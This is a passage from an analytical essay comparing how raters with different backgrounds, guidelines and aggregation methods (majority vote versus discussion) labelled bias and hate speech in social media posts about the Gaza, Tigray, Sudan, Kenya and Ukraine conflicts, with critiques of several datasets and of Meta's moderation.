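| Bias Bluff Busters | 1,800, from batches 1–2 | 47 (2.6%) | 193 (10.7%) | 492 (27.3%) | 567 (31.5%) |
| Groningen | Batches 1–2 | 42% | 5% | Not reported | 52% |
| Sina | 10,800, from batches 1–12 | 2,916 (27.0%) | 285 (2.6%) | 211 (2.0%) | 6,824 (63.2%) |

The Groningen team labelled the same two batches as Bias Bluff Busters, but its published percentages add up to 118: 52% unbiased, 42% biased against Palestine, 5% against Israel, 3% against both, and 16% unclear or not applicable. The first four add up to 102, so they may be shares of only the posts that received a definite verdict. In that case, the team would have labelled about 35% of all posts as biased against Palestine. Either way, it found roughly eight times as many posts biased against Palestine as against Israel. Sina's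 figures include ten more batches. The organisers built every batch in the same way, so it is reasonable to compare Sina's percentages, but not its counts, with those of the other teams.

### Whether Hamas counts as Palestine

Pareti and colleagues took unusual care over their own biases. The raters discussed their assumptions about the conflict before they began, and they had to justify each label before applying it. Among other tests, they asked whether they would give a post the same label if it had originally been written in Arabic or Hebrew. Three of the four raters had no stake in the conflict. The fourth was ethnically Jewish and originally from Eastern Europe, but the team did not publish labels by rater, so readers cannot check whether hers differed.

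A definition affected the team's results far more than any of these precautions. The team treated Hamas as separate from Palestine, so a post attacking Hamas was labelled "biased against others" unless it explicitly linked the two. Most of the 492 posts in that category were about Hamas. If all of them moved to "biased against Palestine", that count would rise from 47 to 539, or 29.9% of the team's posts, compared with 10.7% labelled as biased against Israel. Across all the labels in the competition, the shares were 29.2% and 10.9%. The close match is partly luck, because some of the 492 posts concerned other parties and the three most productive teams supplied 56% of all the labels. Even so, this one decision is enough to turn a four-to-one majority of posts biased against Israel into a nearly three-to-one majority biased against Palestine, without any change in how the raters read the posts.

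There are reasonable arguments for both definitions. Hamas is an organisation, and a reader can condemn it without prejudice against Palestinians, many of whom oppose it. But Hamas also governed Gaza, and writers who favour Israel's conduct of the war often make their case by attacking Hamas. One French post accused Hamas of hiding among civilians and praised Israel's efforts to spare them. Fourteen of the sixteen teams labelled that post biased against Palestine. Pareti and colleagues also treated the two sides differently. They counted Israel's army as part of Israel, so an insult to Israeli soldiers was bias against Israel, while an insult to Hamas fighters was not bias against Palestine. They excluded individual politicians on both sides, including Benjamin Netanyahu.

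The Groningen team defined bias as the use of one side's narrative. Its guidelines list "Hamas is a terrorist organization" as part of the Israeli narrative and "Israel is committing genocide" as part of the Palestinian one, and a text that adopted either counted as biased against the other side. This rule had some odd results. In one post, a woman pleaded for her 85-year-old grandmother, whom Hamas had taken to Gaza, and blamed the Israeli government for abandoning her. The post did not mention Palestinians, but the team labelled it biased against Palestine because it matched the theme that Israel should protect its citizens.

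Al Khatib and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggest replacing the two labels with "pro-Israel" and "pro-Palestine", since a text can favour one side without attacking the other. Pareti and colleagues also wanted labels for favourable bias, and had marked some posts that praised a side as "unclear" because no other label fit. The two teams might have agreed much more often with such labels, since a post that calls Hamas fighters monsters leans towards Israel whether or not it also insults Palestinians.

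Bias Bluff Busters also gave its raters a glossary of loaded terms. "Genocide", "massacre" and "war crimes" counted as bias against Israel, and "self-defense" as bias in its favour. For Hamas members, "militants" and "fighters" were neutral, "terrorists" showed bias against them, and "resistance" showed bias for them. Raters could treat "hostages" as neutral for people held by Hamas, but not for people held by Israel. The team warned that these choices might reflect its own bias.

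A glossary makes labels more consistent by settling some disputes before anyone reads a post. The International Court of Justice was then considering whether "genocide" was a slur or an accurate description, but the glossary counted the word as a sign of bias whatever the court decided. Without such a rule, raters disagreed about similar words. Of the sixteen teams, nine found a post about a continuing "massacre of civilians" in Gaza biased against Israel, five found it unbiased and two found it biased against Palestine.

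ChatGPT's apparent performance depended on the same question about Hamas. Pareti and colleagues used it as an extra rater for their 1,800 posts, and its agreement with the humans was poor (alpha 0.143). They then removed what they called excusable errors, including 788 posts that ChatGPT had labelled biased against Palestine because it equated Hamas with Palestine. That broke one of the team's rules, but the rule wasn't in the prompt. Alpha rose to 0.315, and the team concluded that ChatGPT could reach agreement comparable to that of humans.

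The higher figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because removing labels that broke the team's own rule was bound to raise agreement with the team. The 788 labels were also 44% of the posts, close to the Groningen team's 42%. ChatGPT might have looked like a fairly typical rater if the Groningen team had tested it. A better test would have added the rule to the prompt and run all the posts again.

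### What the raters' position might explain

The definition of Hamas does not fully explain the results. The Birzeit students found about as much bias against Palestine as the competition as a whole, but only a quarter as much bias against Israel (2.6% compared with 10.9%), as one would expect if partisans overlook slant in their own favour.

Another possible explanation is the definition of bias in their guidelines. Duaibes and colleagues drew on the anti-racism work of United Nations and European bodies, and defined bias as an inclination or prejudice that is often unfair and typically based on grounds such as race, religion or nationality. Under this definition, harsh words about Israel are biased only if they are unfair, and a rater who believes the accusations will seldom think they are. The definition lets the rater's view of the war affect the label more than a glossary does.

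The French posts are another reason not to attribute every difference in labelling to the raters' sympathies. The Birzeit students labelled 807 of 2,160 French posts biased against Palestine, more than in any other language, and only 19 biased against Israel. The Groningen team found more bias against Israel in French posts than in posts in any other language. Both teams found far more bias against Palestine overall, so a general sympathy for one side cannot account for their disagreement over the French posts. Differences in batches or translations may have contributed.

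Each team in these comparisons had its own raters and its own guidelines, so the comparisons can't separate the effects of the two. To do that, the organisers would have needed Palestinian, Israeli and third-party raters to label the same posts under both the Groningen and the Bias Bluff Busters guidelines. If the raters' position mattered most, people from the same group would give similar labels under both. The closest the competition came to this test was with its two mainly European teams, which had almost identical internal agreement but got opposite results. That suggests that the guidelines were the main cause of the gap between them.

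Knowing a post's language may also have influenced the raters. They labelled just over half of the Hebrew posts biased against Palestine and only about 2.5% biased against Israel. Zaghouani and colleagues note that one might expect this from the media of a country at war, but that raters who knew a post was originally in Hebrew may have expected bias against Palestine. They suggest hiding the language in future. Pareti and colleagues disagree, because the language helps a rater work out how the writer is connected to the two sides.

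### A prize for labelling like the other teams

One of the competition's four prizes, for "consistency", went to the team whose labels most resembled those of the other teams. The organisers compared each team's labels on the first two batches with everyone else's using macro F1, which measures how well two sets of labels match and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The Lexicon Ladies won with 33.1 out of 100. Bias Bluff Busters scored 21.0 and came thirteenth of sixteen.

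A team can score low because its work was careless or because it made a defensible choice that few others made, such as treating Hamas separately, and the score doesn't show which. The centre also depends on which teams enter. Half of the raters in this competition were native speakers of Arabic. If an Israeli team had taken part and seen the posts as the pro-Israeli students in the Beirut study saw the news, it would probably have finished near the bottom. If a dozen Israeli teams had taken part, the Birzeit students might have finished near the bottom instead.

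Two of the organisers co-wrote papers for competing teams. Mustafa Jarrar co-wrote the Sina team's paper, and Wajdi Zaghouani, the first author of the overview, co-wrote *Narrative Navigators at FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task* (AlEmadi, ElMesselmani and colleagues, 2024), the paper of the team that came third for consistency. This gave them no control over the consistency scores, which came from a formula. But organisers judged the guidelines checklist, on which Narrative Navigators got full marks and Sina only three points out of eight.

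A choice about Hamas can also affect people who have never read the guidelines. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used the FIGNEWS posts to test how well AI models detect political bias. Three researchers relabelled the posts, settled their differences in discussion, and treated the result as the human benchmark. Their definition of bias against Palestine includes negative framing of "Palestinian groups", which would naturally cover Hamas. A model that labelled posts exactly as Bias Bluff Busters did would therefore lose marks where the two definitions differ. OpenAI's GPT-5, given no labelling instructions, had a kappa of 0.338 with this benchmark, and some of the disagreement may come from definitions it had not seen.

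Other datasets on the war relied on even fewer raters. For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), one trained rater labelled 1,057 Reddit comments as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. The paper used those labels both to define the categories and to check a language model's labels for more than 42,000 comments. With only one rater, it could not report disagreement, so readers cannot tell which comments another person would have labelled differently. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), which covers English and Arabic posts, trained its raters and adjudicated their disagreements, but its organisers still warn that the raters' political and cultural biases may remain in the data.

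### Facebook's removals, judged by the rules and by opinion

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked raters two questions about each post, whereas the FIGNEWS raters answered one. They gathered 448 Arabic posts that users reported Facebook had removed, most of them about the fighting of May 2021. Ten raters from Arab countries judged each post, first against Facebook's community standards and then by their own opinion of whether it should be removed, regardless of the standards.

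The researchers recruited the 106 raters through Appen, a company that supplies online workers, and did not tell them that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. The raters saw Arabic translations of 24 rules under five headings, such as safety and objectionable content. For each post, they chose the rule it broke, if any, under each heading. The researchers mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and rejected anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. The researchers disclose that two of them are Arabs who sympathise with the Palestinians and that the third is neutral.

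Raters found no violation in 59.4% of their 4,480 judgments under Facebook's rules, but they opposed removal in 71.2% of their personal opinions. The votes on individual posts show the same difference.

| Votes out of ten | Breaks Facebook's rules | Should be removed, in the rater's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| All ten say yes | 44 posts | 6 posts |
| At least seven say yes | 147 | 72 |
| Four to six say yes | 65 | 98 |
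| At least seven say no | 236 | 278 |
| All ten say no | 125 | 155 |

The opinion question alone does not show whether raters who wanted to keep a post thought it complied with the rules or thought the rules were wrong. The second question separates these objections. In at least 12% of all judgments, the rater found a violation but would still have left the post up, which is an objection to the rule itself. A company could respond to that objection by changing the rule, and to the other by retraining its reviewers.

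The two answers also show that raters can set their own views aside to some extent. They agreed more when applying the rules (kappa 0.522) than when giving their personal opinion (0.366). Posts attacking Jews, Israelis or religious groups drew the most votes for removal, and eight of the ten raters would have taken down one that read "God damn the Jews". The raters mostly wanted to keep posts supporting Palestine and Palestinian armed groups, rather than everything that came from their own side.

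Chatbot developers could adopt this method with little extra work. Lambert left open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and it is impossible to tell from preference data that records only one choice per comparison. If raters first picked the answer that better fits the guidelines and then the one they prefer, any difference between the two choices would be evidence on this question. The order may matter, however. Magdy and colleagues always asked for the rater's opinion last and told raters to disregard the guidelines when giving it, which may have encouraged raters to look for a difference.

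### What an Arab panel cannot show

Magdy and colleagues conclude that Facebook misapplied its standards to most of these posts. The ratings do not quite establish that, because the raters and Facebook may have applied different versions of the rule. Facebook banned praise of people or groups engaged in terrorism, but the definition shown to the raters did not name any such people or groups. Facebook removed a post asking God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, but none of the ten raters would have done so. The raters seem to have read it as an ordinary prayer for the dead, while someone who regards Hamas as a terrorist organisation may well read it as praise of a terrorist. Palestinian resistance was the subject of 41% of the posts, so much of the main result depends on how the raters saw Hamas, as it did in FIGNEWS.

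Drawing the panel from one side also makes it unclear why the raters disagreed with Facebook. Arab raters may have read the posts differently from other people, or most users anywhere might have found Facebook too strict. Magdy and colleagues call this a critical limitation, since the first explanation would call for reviewers who know the culture better and the second for different standards everywhere. Non-Arab raters would help, but few could read the posts without a translation, which can lose the context in dispute. The study also had no Hebrew posts, so it cannot show whether Facebook treated Israelis any better.

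How the researchers collected the posts also limits the result. One of them published a form on his Facebook account, which had about 10,000 followers, asking people to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. Users shared the form more than 1,300 times and sent in 588 responses, of which 448 were complete enough to use. Of the contributors, 44% were in Egypt and only 4% in Palestine, and 93% considered Facebook highly biased. People are more likely to submit a removal that angered them than one they thought they deserved.

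The effect of such selection can be large. Suppose Facebook had removed 300 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and users submitted 30% of the wrongful removals and 10% of the justified ones. The researchers would receive 30 wrongful removals and 20 justified ones, so the error rate would appear to be 60% when it was really one in three. Facebook's actual error rate could be higher or lower than one in three, but the 59.4% in this study is not an estimate of it. As Magdy and colleagues point out, only Facebook could draw a random sample of removed posts.

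To check whether the posts were genuine, the researchers published ten of them from a new account, and Facebook banned the account the next day. This makes it plausible that Facebook objected to posts like these, but it doesn't confirm that Facebook had removed each of the 448. The study also had no comparison group of similar posts that Facebook had left up. If the raters had found violations in those just as often, Facebook's choices would have looked close to arbitrary to them.

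### Reviewers who understood the dialect

Facebook's owner, Meta, had meanwhile commissioned BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business, to review how it had moderated posts about Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR (2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had let through more Hebrew content that broke its rules. The review drew on Meta's internal data, so it supports the users' complaint in a way that their own submissions could not. But BSR acknowledges that there was no "ground truth", meaning an independent measure of how much content on each side broke the rules.

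BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff had set out to harm either side, and attributed the difference to causes that included the choice of reviewers. Arabic dialects vary widely, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. It also had too few reviewers in both languages when the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. Meta trained its Arabic classifier, a program that flags posts likely to break the rules, on reviewers' past decisions, and BSR thought the program had probably learned their errors. Meta had no such program for hostile speech in Hebrew, which helps to explain why it missed more of that speech. American law also contributed, because Meta based its list of dangerous organisations partly on official lists of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on organisations that identify as Muslim.

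These findings give another explanation for the gap between Facebook and the Arab raters. Some of the reviewers who made the original decisions may have misunderstood the posts rather than disapproved of them. Sirotkina's distinction between skill and identity separates these two cases, but skill and identity are hard to separate in practice. BSR notes that reviewers of Hebrew posts were fluent and very likely to understand the context, because people speak Hebrew mainly in Israel. For the same reason, many of them probably had ties to the Israeli side, just as reviewers who grew up with Palestinian Arabic will often have ties to the Palestinian side.

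In November 2024 Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect, according to its final update on the review (Meta, 2025). It expected fewer errors but gave no figures. In the same update, Meta dropped a recommendation to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources.

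## Tigray and Sudan: majority vote against discussion

While Meta was short of reviewers who understood Palestinian Arabic, it was also moderating posts about a far deadlier war in Ethiopia. From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopian federal troops, Eritrean troops and militias from the Amhara region fought the forces of Tigray, a northern region that the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) governed. Estimates of the death toll range from 600,000 to 800,000. Seven people who knew the region well later labelled posts about the war, first separately and then after discussion, so researchers could compare majority vote with discussion among the same raters.

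### Seven experts and 340 posts

The comparison comes from *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025), a paper by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities. In *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, the paper's lead author, Ali (2026), describes the seven raters as activists, journalists and a former content moderator. They labelled 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million Twitter (now X) posts, using categories based on the platform's own rules. The work took four months. In *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, Iyer (2025) reports that the researchers kept it to about an hour a week to limit the raters' distress.

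The raters disagreed on 71% of the posts at first and on 40% after five meetings. The researchers also compared the labels a majority vote would have given with those the group reached through discussion, and 51% differed. If the 51% covers all 340 posts, discussion changed the majority's label on about 72% of the disputed ones, because the raters had agreed on the rest from the start. If it covers only the disputed posts, discussion changed about 36% of all the labels. Some of these changes may be minor, since a post could move from one category of harm to another and still break the rules.

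allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* describes a post in Amharic that read "Clean the cockroaches". It could pass for advice about a kitchen, but the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. A rater who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout missed the meaning. A diaspora rater who had spent the war archiving hateful posts saw it quickly. If most of a panel had been offline during the war, a vote would have cleared the post, whereas in a discussion the archivist could explain the phrase to the others.

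Iyer adds that the journalists were better at spotting misinformation and the activists at spotting slurs. Discussion has an advantage over majority vote when raters know different things. It helped less with judgments that depended on more than knowledge, and the raters struggled to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising.

### What "Woyane" means

One disputed post contained the word "Woyane". The raters discovered that they understood it differently only when they discussed why their labels differed.

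| Who uses the word | What it means | How a platform might treat an attack on "Woyane" |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrayans | "Revolutionary" | As criticism of revolutionaries |
| Eritreans | The TPLF | As criticism of a political party |
| The Ethiopian government and its wartime allies | Often Tigrayans in general, as supposed members of the TPLF | As an attack on an ethnic group |

The last column matters because platforms may protect ethnic groups more strictly than political parties, as Ali points out. A rater who reads "drive out the Woyane" as a slogan against a party might leave it up, while one who reads it as a call to expel Tigrayans would remove it. The teams that labelled posts about Gaza faced the same problem with Hamas and Palestine. Bias Bluff Busters settled it in advance with one rule for nearly every post, whereas raters who discuss each post can consider who wrote it.

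A mistake about such a word can put someone in danger. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) describes Facebook posts that gave the name, photograph and workplace of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, and alleged that he had ties to the TPLF. His son repeatedly tried to have the posts taken down. Militiamen murdered the professor in 2021.

Even a rater who knows all three meanings has to judge which one the writer intended. A Tigrayan and a supporter of the federal government could both know how the other side uses "Woyane" and still disagree about whether an Amharic post attacks a party or a people. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about the word, but the raters may still disagree for political reasons.

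### The larger group wins the vote

The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial content moderators who worked for an outsourcing company that settled disagreements by majority vote. Iyer describes them as former moderators, while Ali describes them as current ones. In the moderators' experience, the "larger ethnic or gender group consistently wins", whether or not it is right. The platform's representatives usually had the final say.

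Gebrekidan (2024), in *Content moderation*, gives staff numbers for one such workplace. She moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a Meta contractor. Sama started with 14 Amharic speakers in 2019 and hired its first eight Tigrinya speakers in March 2021, four months into the war. It managed the two groups as one team.

If Sama had drawn panels at random from these 22 people and everyone had voted with their own language group, larger panels would have favored the Amharic speakers more. They made up 64% of the team, but they would have had a majority on 71% of three-person panels and 82% of seven-person panels, and they would have won every vote of the whole team.

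In 2022 Sama hired another twelve Tigrinya speakers. If the Amharic group didn't grow, Tigrinya speakers became the majority, and under the same assumption the labels would have changed too. Real votes were probably less predictable, because Amharic is a common language across Ethiopia and its speakers on the team didn't necessarily share an ethnicity or a view of the war.

Recruiting raters in proportion to the population would not solve the problem. About 6% of Ethiopians live in Tigray, so three people drawn at random nationwide would include a majority from Tigray about 1% of the time. Recruiting equal numbers from each side would prevent one side from outvoting the other, but it would produce many ties that the company would need a rule to resolve.

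This evidence is testimony, not a record of votes, so it can't show how often the larger group won or was wrong. Gebrekidan also co-wrote the Tigray study, so her account does not independently confirm its interviews. The arithmetic supports the moderators' complaint only to the extent that votes followed group lines.

Sama's moderators met every two weeks to discuss posts they had disagreed about, in sessions Gebrekidan calls "another war zone". Management could not resolve some of the disputes. The moderators had 50 seconds for each post and lost a quarterly bonus of $100 if their accuracy fell below 90%, whereas the seven experts had neither the time limit nor the penalty. According to allAfrica, the researchers think such penalties discourage knowledgeable moderators from objecting.

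The raters may also have had more in common. The researchers chose them for their expertise and did not try to recruit equal numbers of committed opponents. DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content* describes the war as a genocide, and the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, reached the same conclusion about the treatment of Tigrayans. Abbink, an Africa scholar at Leiden University, attributes wartime disinformation mainly to the TPLF and its sympathisers, and less to the federal government. Raters who shared his view might have resisted some of the labels the group agreed on. The drop from 71% to 40% is good evidence that informed people can learn from one another, but weaker evidence that discussion works between enemies.

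### Amharic posts and raters who may not have read them

The seven experts at least understood the languages. *The 5Js in Ethiopia*, by Ayele, Belay and colleagues, used labels from online workers, many of whom apparently did not. The workers labelled 5,400 Amharic tweets from periods of violence or political tension that began each June from 2018 to 2022. Three people labelled each tweet as hate, offensive, normal or unsure, for ten US cents per batch of 15, and the majority decided the label.

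Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it works for three or more raters, who can be different people for each tweet. Two earlier trials had produced 0.15 and 0.25. For 801 tweets, all three raters chose different labels, so a fourth person labeled the tweet to break the tie. The researchers dropped the 134 tweets for which the fourth person chose yet another label.

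Of the 579 workers, 207 were in Ethiopia and 197 in Pakistan. Ayele and colleagues suspected that many of them used Google Translate or clicked without reading, and banned 154 from the project. When the researchers limited the task to workers in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, nobody started it for two days. When they reopened it to anyone worldwide who claimed to speak Amharic, workers finished it in an hour and a half. The researchers repeated the test and got the same result.

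Majority voting did not remove these errors. In one case all three workers labelled a harmless tweet as hate, while tweets that abused ethnic groups were labelled normal. Majority voting also doesn't distinguish ignorance from political disagreement, so two workers who can't read Amharic can outvote one who can, just as a larger ethnic group can outvote a smaller one.

The 0.34 is therefore a poor measure of how divided Ethiopians are over hate speech. Ayele and colleagues did not report the workers' ethnicity, so nobody can check whether Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan raters judged the tweets differently. Earlier teams that labelled Amharic posts in the laboratory reached kappas of 0.57 and 0.8. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) reports 0.971 for two people who labelled posts in Amharic and Afan Oromo, another major Ethiopian language. That figure may overstate how easily raters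 agree, because Chala excluded 113 of the original 951 posts for not fitting the final categories, and the two raters may share an outlook. Still, competent raters can evidently agree far more than the online workers did.

Organised groups can also create a majority. Chala describes rival political groups in Ethiopia that report posts in large numbers, sometimes for breaking the rules and sometimes because the groups dislike the politics. A platform that counts these reports is measuring which group is better organised. Other systems try to avoid this problem by weighting raters with a statistical model or rewarding agreement across camps, but the peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan chose discussion.

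### Peacebuilders who labelled their own conflicts

*Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of peacebuilders who helped build classifiers. One group, six Kenyans, looked for polarising posts, meaning those that stereotyped, dehumanised or vilified a group, treated its members as interchangeable, or called for violence. The other group, five Sudanese, looked for hate speech about the war in their country. Both groups helped define the categories before labelling anything.

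The Kenyan group included people from civil society, the media and the government. Some worked for the National Cohesion and Integration Commission or for a peacebuilding committee at the Ministry of the Interior. These members count as state-aligned raters whenever a post concerns a conflict to which the government is a party. The Sudanese group came from independent research institutions and activist networks and had no government staff. Its members included an investigator of human rights abuses and organisers from youth movements.

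At least three people independently labelled each post as not, potentially or definitely polarising or hateful. The rest of the group then checked the posts these raters had marked positive. If the votes tied, the post got the lower of the two labels. The researchers measured disagreement on each post, and the group met online to discuss the most disputed posts and any that a rater had flagged for review. They revised the labels and put some posts through another round. Cheboi and colleagues recommend against settling disagreements by majority vote, although the tie rule shows that they still counted votes.

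This procedure corrects false alarms more readily than missed cases, because a post gets extra scrutiny if one rater marks it as hateful but may never reach the rest of the group if all three overlook it. In Sudan, an Arabic phrase meaning "the wonderful ones" had become an ethnic insult, and even a native speaker who was not following the latest online arguments could miss it. Cheboi and colleagues acknowledge that the tie rule makes their count of harmful posts a minimum. Any overlooked insults would put the true number even further above that count.

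In interviews afterwards, the raters said that ideology and past experience inevitably affected their labels and that "non-bias" was not achievable. The Sudanese raters felt this especially strongly, because they had sometimes read posts right after atrocities in their own country. Several raters saw their lack of neutrality as a sign of what human labels can and cannot provide, and of what users should expect from a classifier trained on them, rather than as a fault to correct.

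They also valued the discussions more than almost any other part of the work. People with different jobs sometimes reached opposite conclusions about a post, and they had to explain their reasoning before they could agree. Their view of the discussions is useful evidence about how they experienced the process, but it does not show that the revised labels were more accurate. The researchers published no comparison of labels before and after discussion, so readers can't tell whether the Kenyan government staff persuaded the others more often than the others persuaded them.

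### How the classifiers performed

The researchers held back about half the posts in each country to test the finished classifiers. The table compares these classifiers with existing models by macro F1, the measure used to rank the FIGNEWS teams, and by two simpler measures.

| Classifier | Macro F1 | Share of harmful posts it found | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudan, hate speech** | | | |
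| Peacebuilders' model | 0.673 | 39% | 43% |
| Best generic Arabic model | 0.606 | 26% | 29% |
| Second generic Arabic model | 0.589 | 24% | 23% |
| Keyword search that the peacebuilders had used before | 0.527 | 10% | 13% |
| **Kenya, polarisation** | | | |
| Best existing model | 0.635 | 33% | 24% |
| Peacebuilders' model | 0.606 | 16% | 37% |
| Second existing model | 0.528 | 58% | 6% |

The Sudan model beat every alternative on all three measures but missed about six in ten hateful posts. The Kenya model came second. It found 10 of the 64 polarising posts in its test, while the best existing model found 21 but raised many more false alarms. With three more correct flags, the Kenya model would have matched that model on macro F1. It was most likely weak because it had too few examples to learn from. Its training data contained only 70 polarising posts, compared with 349 hateful posts in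 the Sudan data.

The same raters labelled the training posts and the test posts, which favours the peacebuilders' models. If the Sudanese raters overlooked insults against one community, their model would learn to overlook them too, and the test would count that as correct. A generic model that flagged those insults would lose marks. The Kenya result shows that this advantage doesn't guarantee first place, but the problem remains in the Sudan comparison.

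Cheboi and colleagues conclude that involving peacebuilders improved the quality of the models, but concede that the numerical differences are not significant. The Sudan model may have performed better only because it was trained on Sudanese posts and the other models were not. To isolate the peacebuilders' contribution, the researchers would have to train a second model on the same posts, with labels from Sudanese people who had no part in defining the categories or discussing disagreements. A separate panel that includes people from other sides of the war should then label the test posts.

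### Why people agree after talking

Discussion can lead raters to the same final label in several ways. The most attractive explanation for their agreement is that they exchange reasons, as when someone explains what "Woyane" means to Eritreans and the others change their labels because they have learned something. But people also defer to a respected journalist or a government official, yield to a good speaker, or give in because the meeting has lasted too long.

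Iyer reports that in some cases one rater in the Tigray study persuaded all the others. The outcome alone does not show whether the discussion worked as it should, as when the archivist recognises a coded threat, or whether one forceful person won the argument.

*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021) gives another reason for caution. In its experiment, the same group judged similar cases more than once, and the researchers changed the names participants saw so that they did not realise they had met before. The groups were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened whatever opinion the majority had held at the start. Combining opinions without discussion made decisions less consistent.

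The Tigray result looks different because raters often replaced the majority's label after discussion, so majority pressure can't be the whole explanation there. Status and persuasion remain possible explanations, since either could let one person overturn a majority.

A better test would begin with every rater labelling each post alone and writing down a reason. Researchers would then randomly assign the raters to groups with different proportions of each side, and have all the groups discuss the same posts. Afterwards each rater would label the posts again in private. Some raters would skip the discussion and only reconsider their answers, to show how much people change their minds without it. Others would read the written reasons without knowing who gave them.

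| Possible cause of agreement | What the researchers would vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reasons | The members of each group | Separate groups reach the same label, and raters apply it to new posts when alone |
| Status | Real names and jobs, or pseudonyms | Senior raters win less often under pseudonyms |
| Persuasive skill | Whether a rater argues for a correct or an incorrect label | The same rater wins almost as often with the incorrect one |
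| Fatigue | The order of the posts and the length of the meeting | Raters give in more often near the end and return to their first label after a rest |

The test for persuasive skill needs some posts with a known answer. A post calling the Axum massacre fake would qualify, because Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press investigated it and corroborated survivors' accounts. Disputed uses of "Woyane" rarely have such a clear answer, so the researchers would have to rely on whether separate groups agree about those posts.

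New posts are important because the fall from 71% to 40% has two possible explanations. The raters may have changed their labels after discussing a post, or they may have learned a common standard over five rounds and started to agree on later posts before discussing them. The second would be stronger evidence of shared reasons, though a group can also learn a dominant member's bias and apply it consistently.

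Pseudonyms may not hide a rater's background, since a Tigrinya speaker's spelling or choice of words may reveal which side of the border she comes from. Hiding her background may also weaken her evidence, because "people in my town use the word this way" is a good reason only if the others know where she lived. Researchers could reveal raters' relevant experience for some posts and hide it for others, then check whether knowing it made the other raters more accurate on posts with known answers or only more willing to defer.

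Discussion is also slow. At the pace of the Tigray study, seven people would need more than 5,000 years to get through its 5.5 million posts. A company could use meetings to settle the meaning of recurring words and apply those decisions more widely, but it would have to revisit them as people invented new insults. If the sides still disagree about a post once everyone understands the words, the company could record each side's label and reason and stop asking the raters to agree.

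## Raters inside the country and raters in the diaspora: Ukraine

In the Tigray study, a diaspora rater recognised "Clean the cockroaches" as a threat, but a rater who had been cut off inside the region missed it. People in a war zone are not always the best judges of what others write about it. A study of Ukrainian tweets came close to testing how much a rater's location matters, because its fifteen raters were split almost evenly between Ukraine and other countries.

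### Fifteen raters, eight of them abroad

For *When a Language Question Is at Stake*, Stetsenko (2023) collected 2,043 Ukrainian-language tweets about the Russian invasion to train programs that detect offensive language. Fifteen volunteers who were familiar with the war labelled the first 300 tweets. Seven of the volunteers were in Ukraine and eight lived abroad. Five of the fifteen were professional linguists, and the others were academics in various fields.

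Stetsenko recorded the raters' locations to reduce the risk of biased labels, although she expected location to make little difference. She assumed that Ukrainians everywhere see the atrocities of the war in much the same way, because they share a strong national identity and often have relatives in Ukraine. Having relatives in danger gives emigrants a stake in the war, but their connection to the country may weaken with time. In a press release quoted by the Kyiv Independent, the director of the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) said of a later survey of refugees in Poland, Germany and Czechia that many were losing or had already lost their connection with Ukraine.

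The raters chose among four labels that separated offensive words from offensive meaning. Stetsenko then reduced these to two, offensive and neutral, based on the meaning. Agreement among the raters was 0.384 (Fleiss' kappa), and the paper does not explain how Stetsenko combined fifteen opinions into one label. It describes one tweet as explicitly neutral and reports that 31% of participants "correctly" recognised this, so the correct label was evidently not decided by majority vote of the panel.

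A model trained on the 300 tweets proposed labels for the next 700, and three linguists living abroad checked them. Two of the linguists came from the panel, and Stetsenko chose them partly because they had agreed well with each other (kappa 0.625). She decided the final labels herself. For the last 1,043 tweets, the linguists checked only those the model was unsure about. Raters in Ukraine therefore rated only 15% of the collection, and they were a minority of the raters for that portion.

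About 40% of the first 300 tweets were labelled offensive, compared with about 22% of the rest. The linguists abroad may have been more lenient, but they also judged different tweets and usually started from a model's suggestion. Stetsenko published only the final labels, so other researchers cannot compare the two groups. With the fifteen original sets of labels, they could check whether raters agreed more within each group than between the groups.

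### How living abroad might change a rating

Ukrainian refugees are not a random sample of Ukrainians. In a survey reported by Worldcrunch, 83% of adult refugees were women. In Rating Group's *All European Study of Ukrainians in Europe* (2023), 59% of respondents had been in Europe for about a year, and most of that group came from the capital or the east, where many people grew up speaking Russian. A panel of refugees will include few soldiers and many easterners, so it should be quicker than a panel inside Ukraine to take offence at a tweet that treats Russian speakers as traitors.

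When emigrants left Ukraine matters because opinion there keeps changing. In May 2022, 82% of people in Ukraine told KIIS that the country should give up no territory under any circumstances, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2022). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia* reports that the figure for a similar question was 53% by late 2025. Emigrants who left in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion and kept their views would now look more hardline than their former neighbours, and would probably be more offended by a tweet that proposes a compromise.

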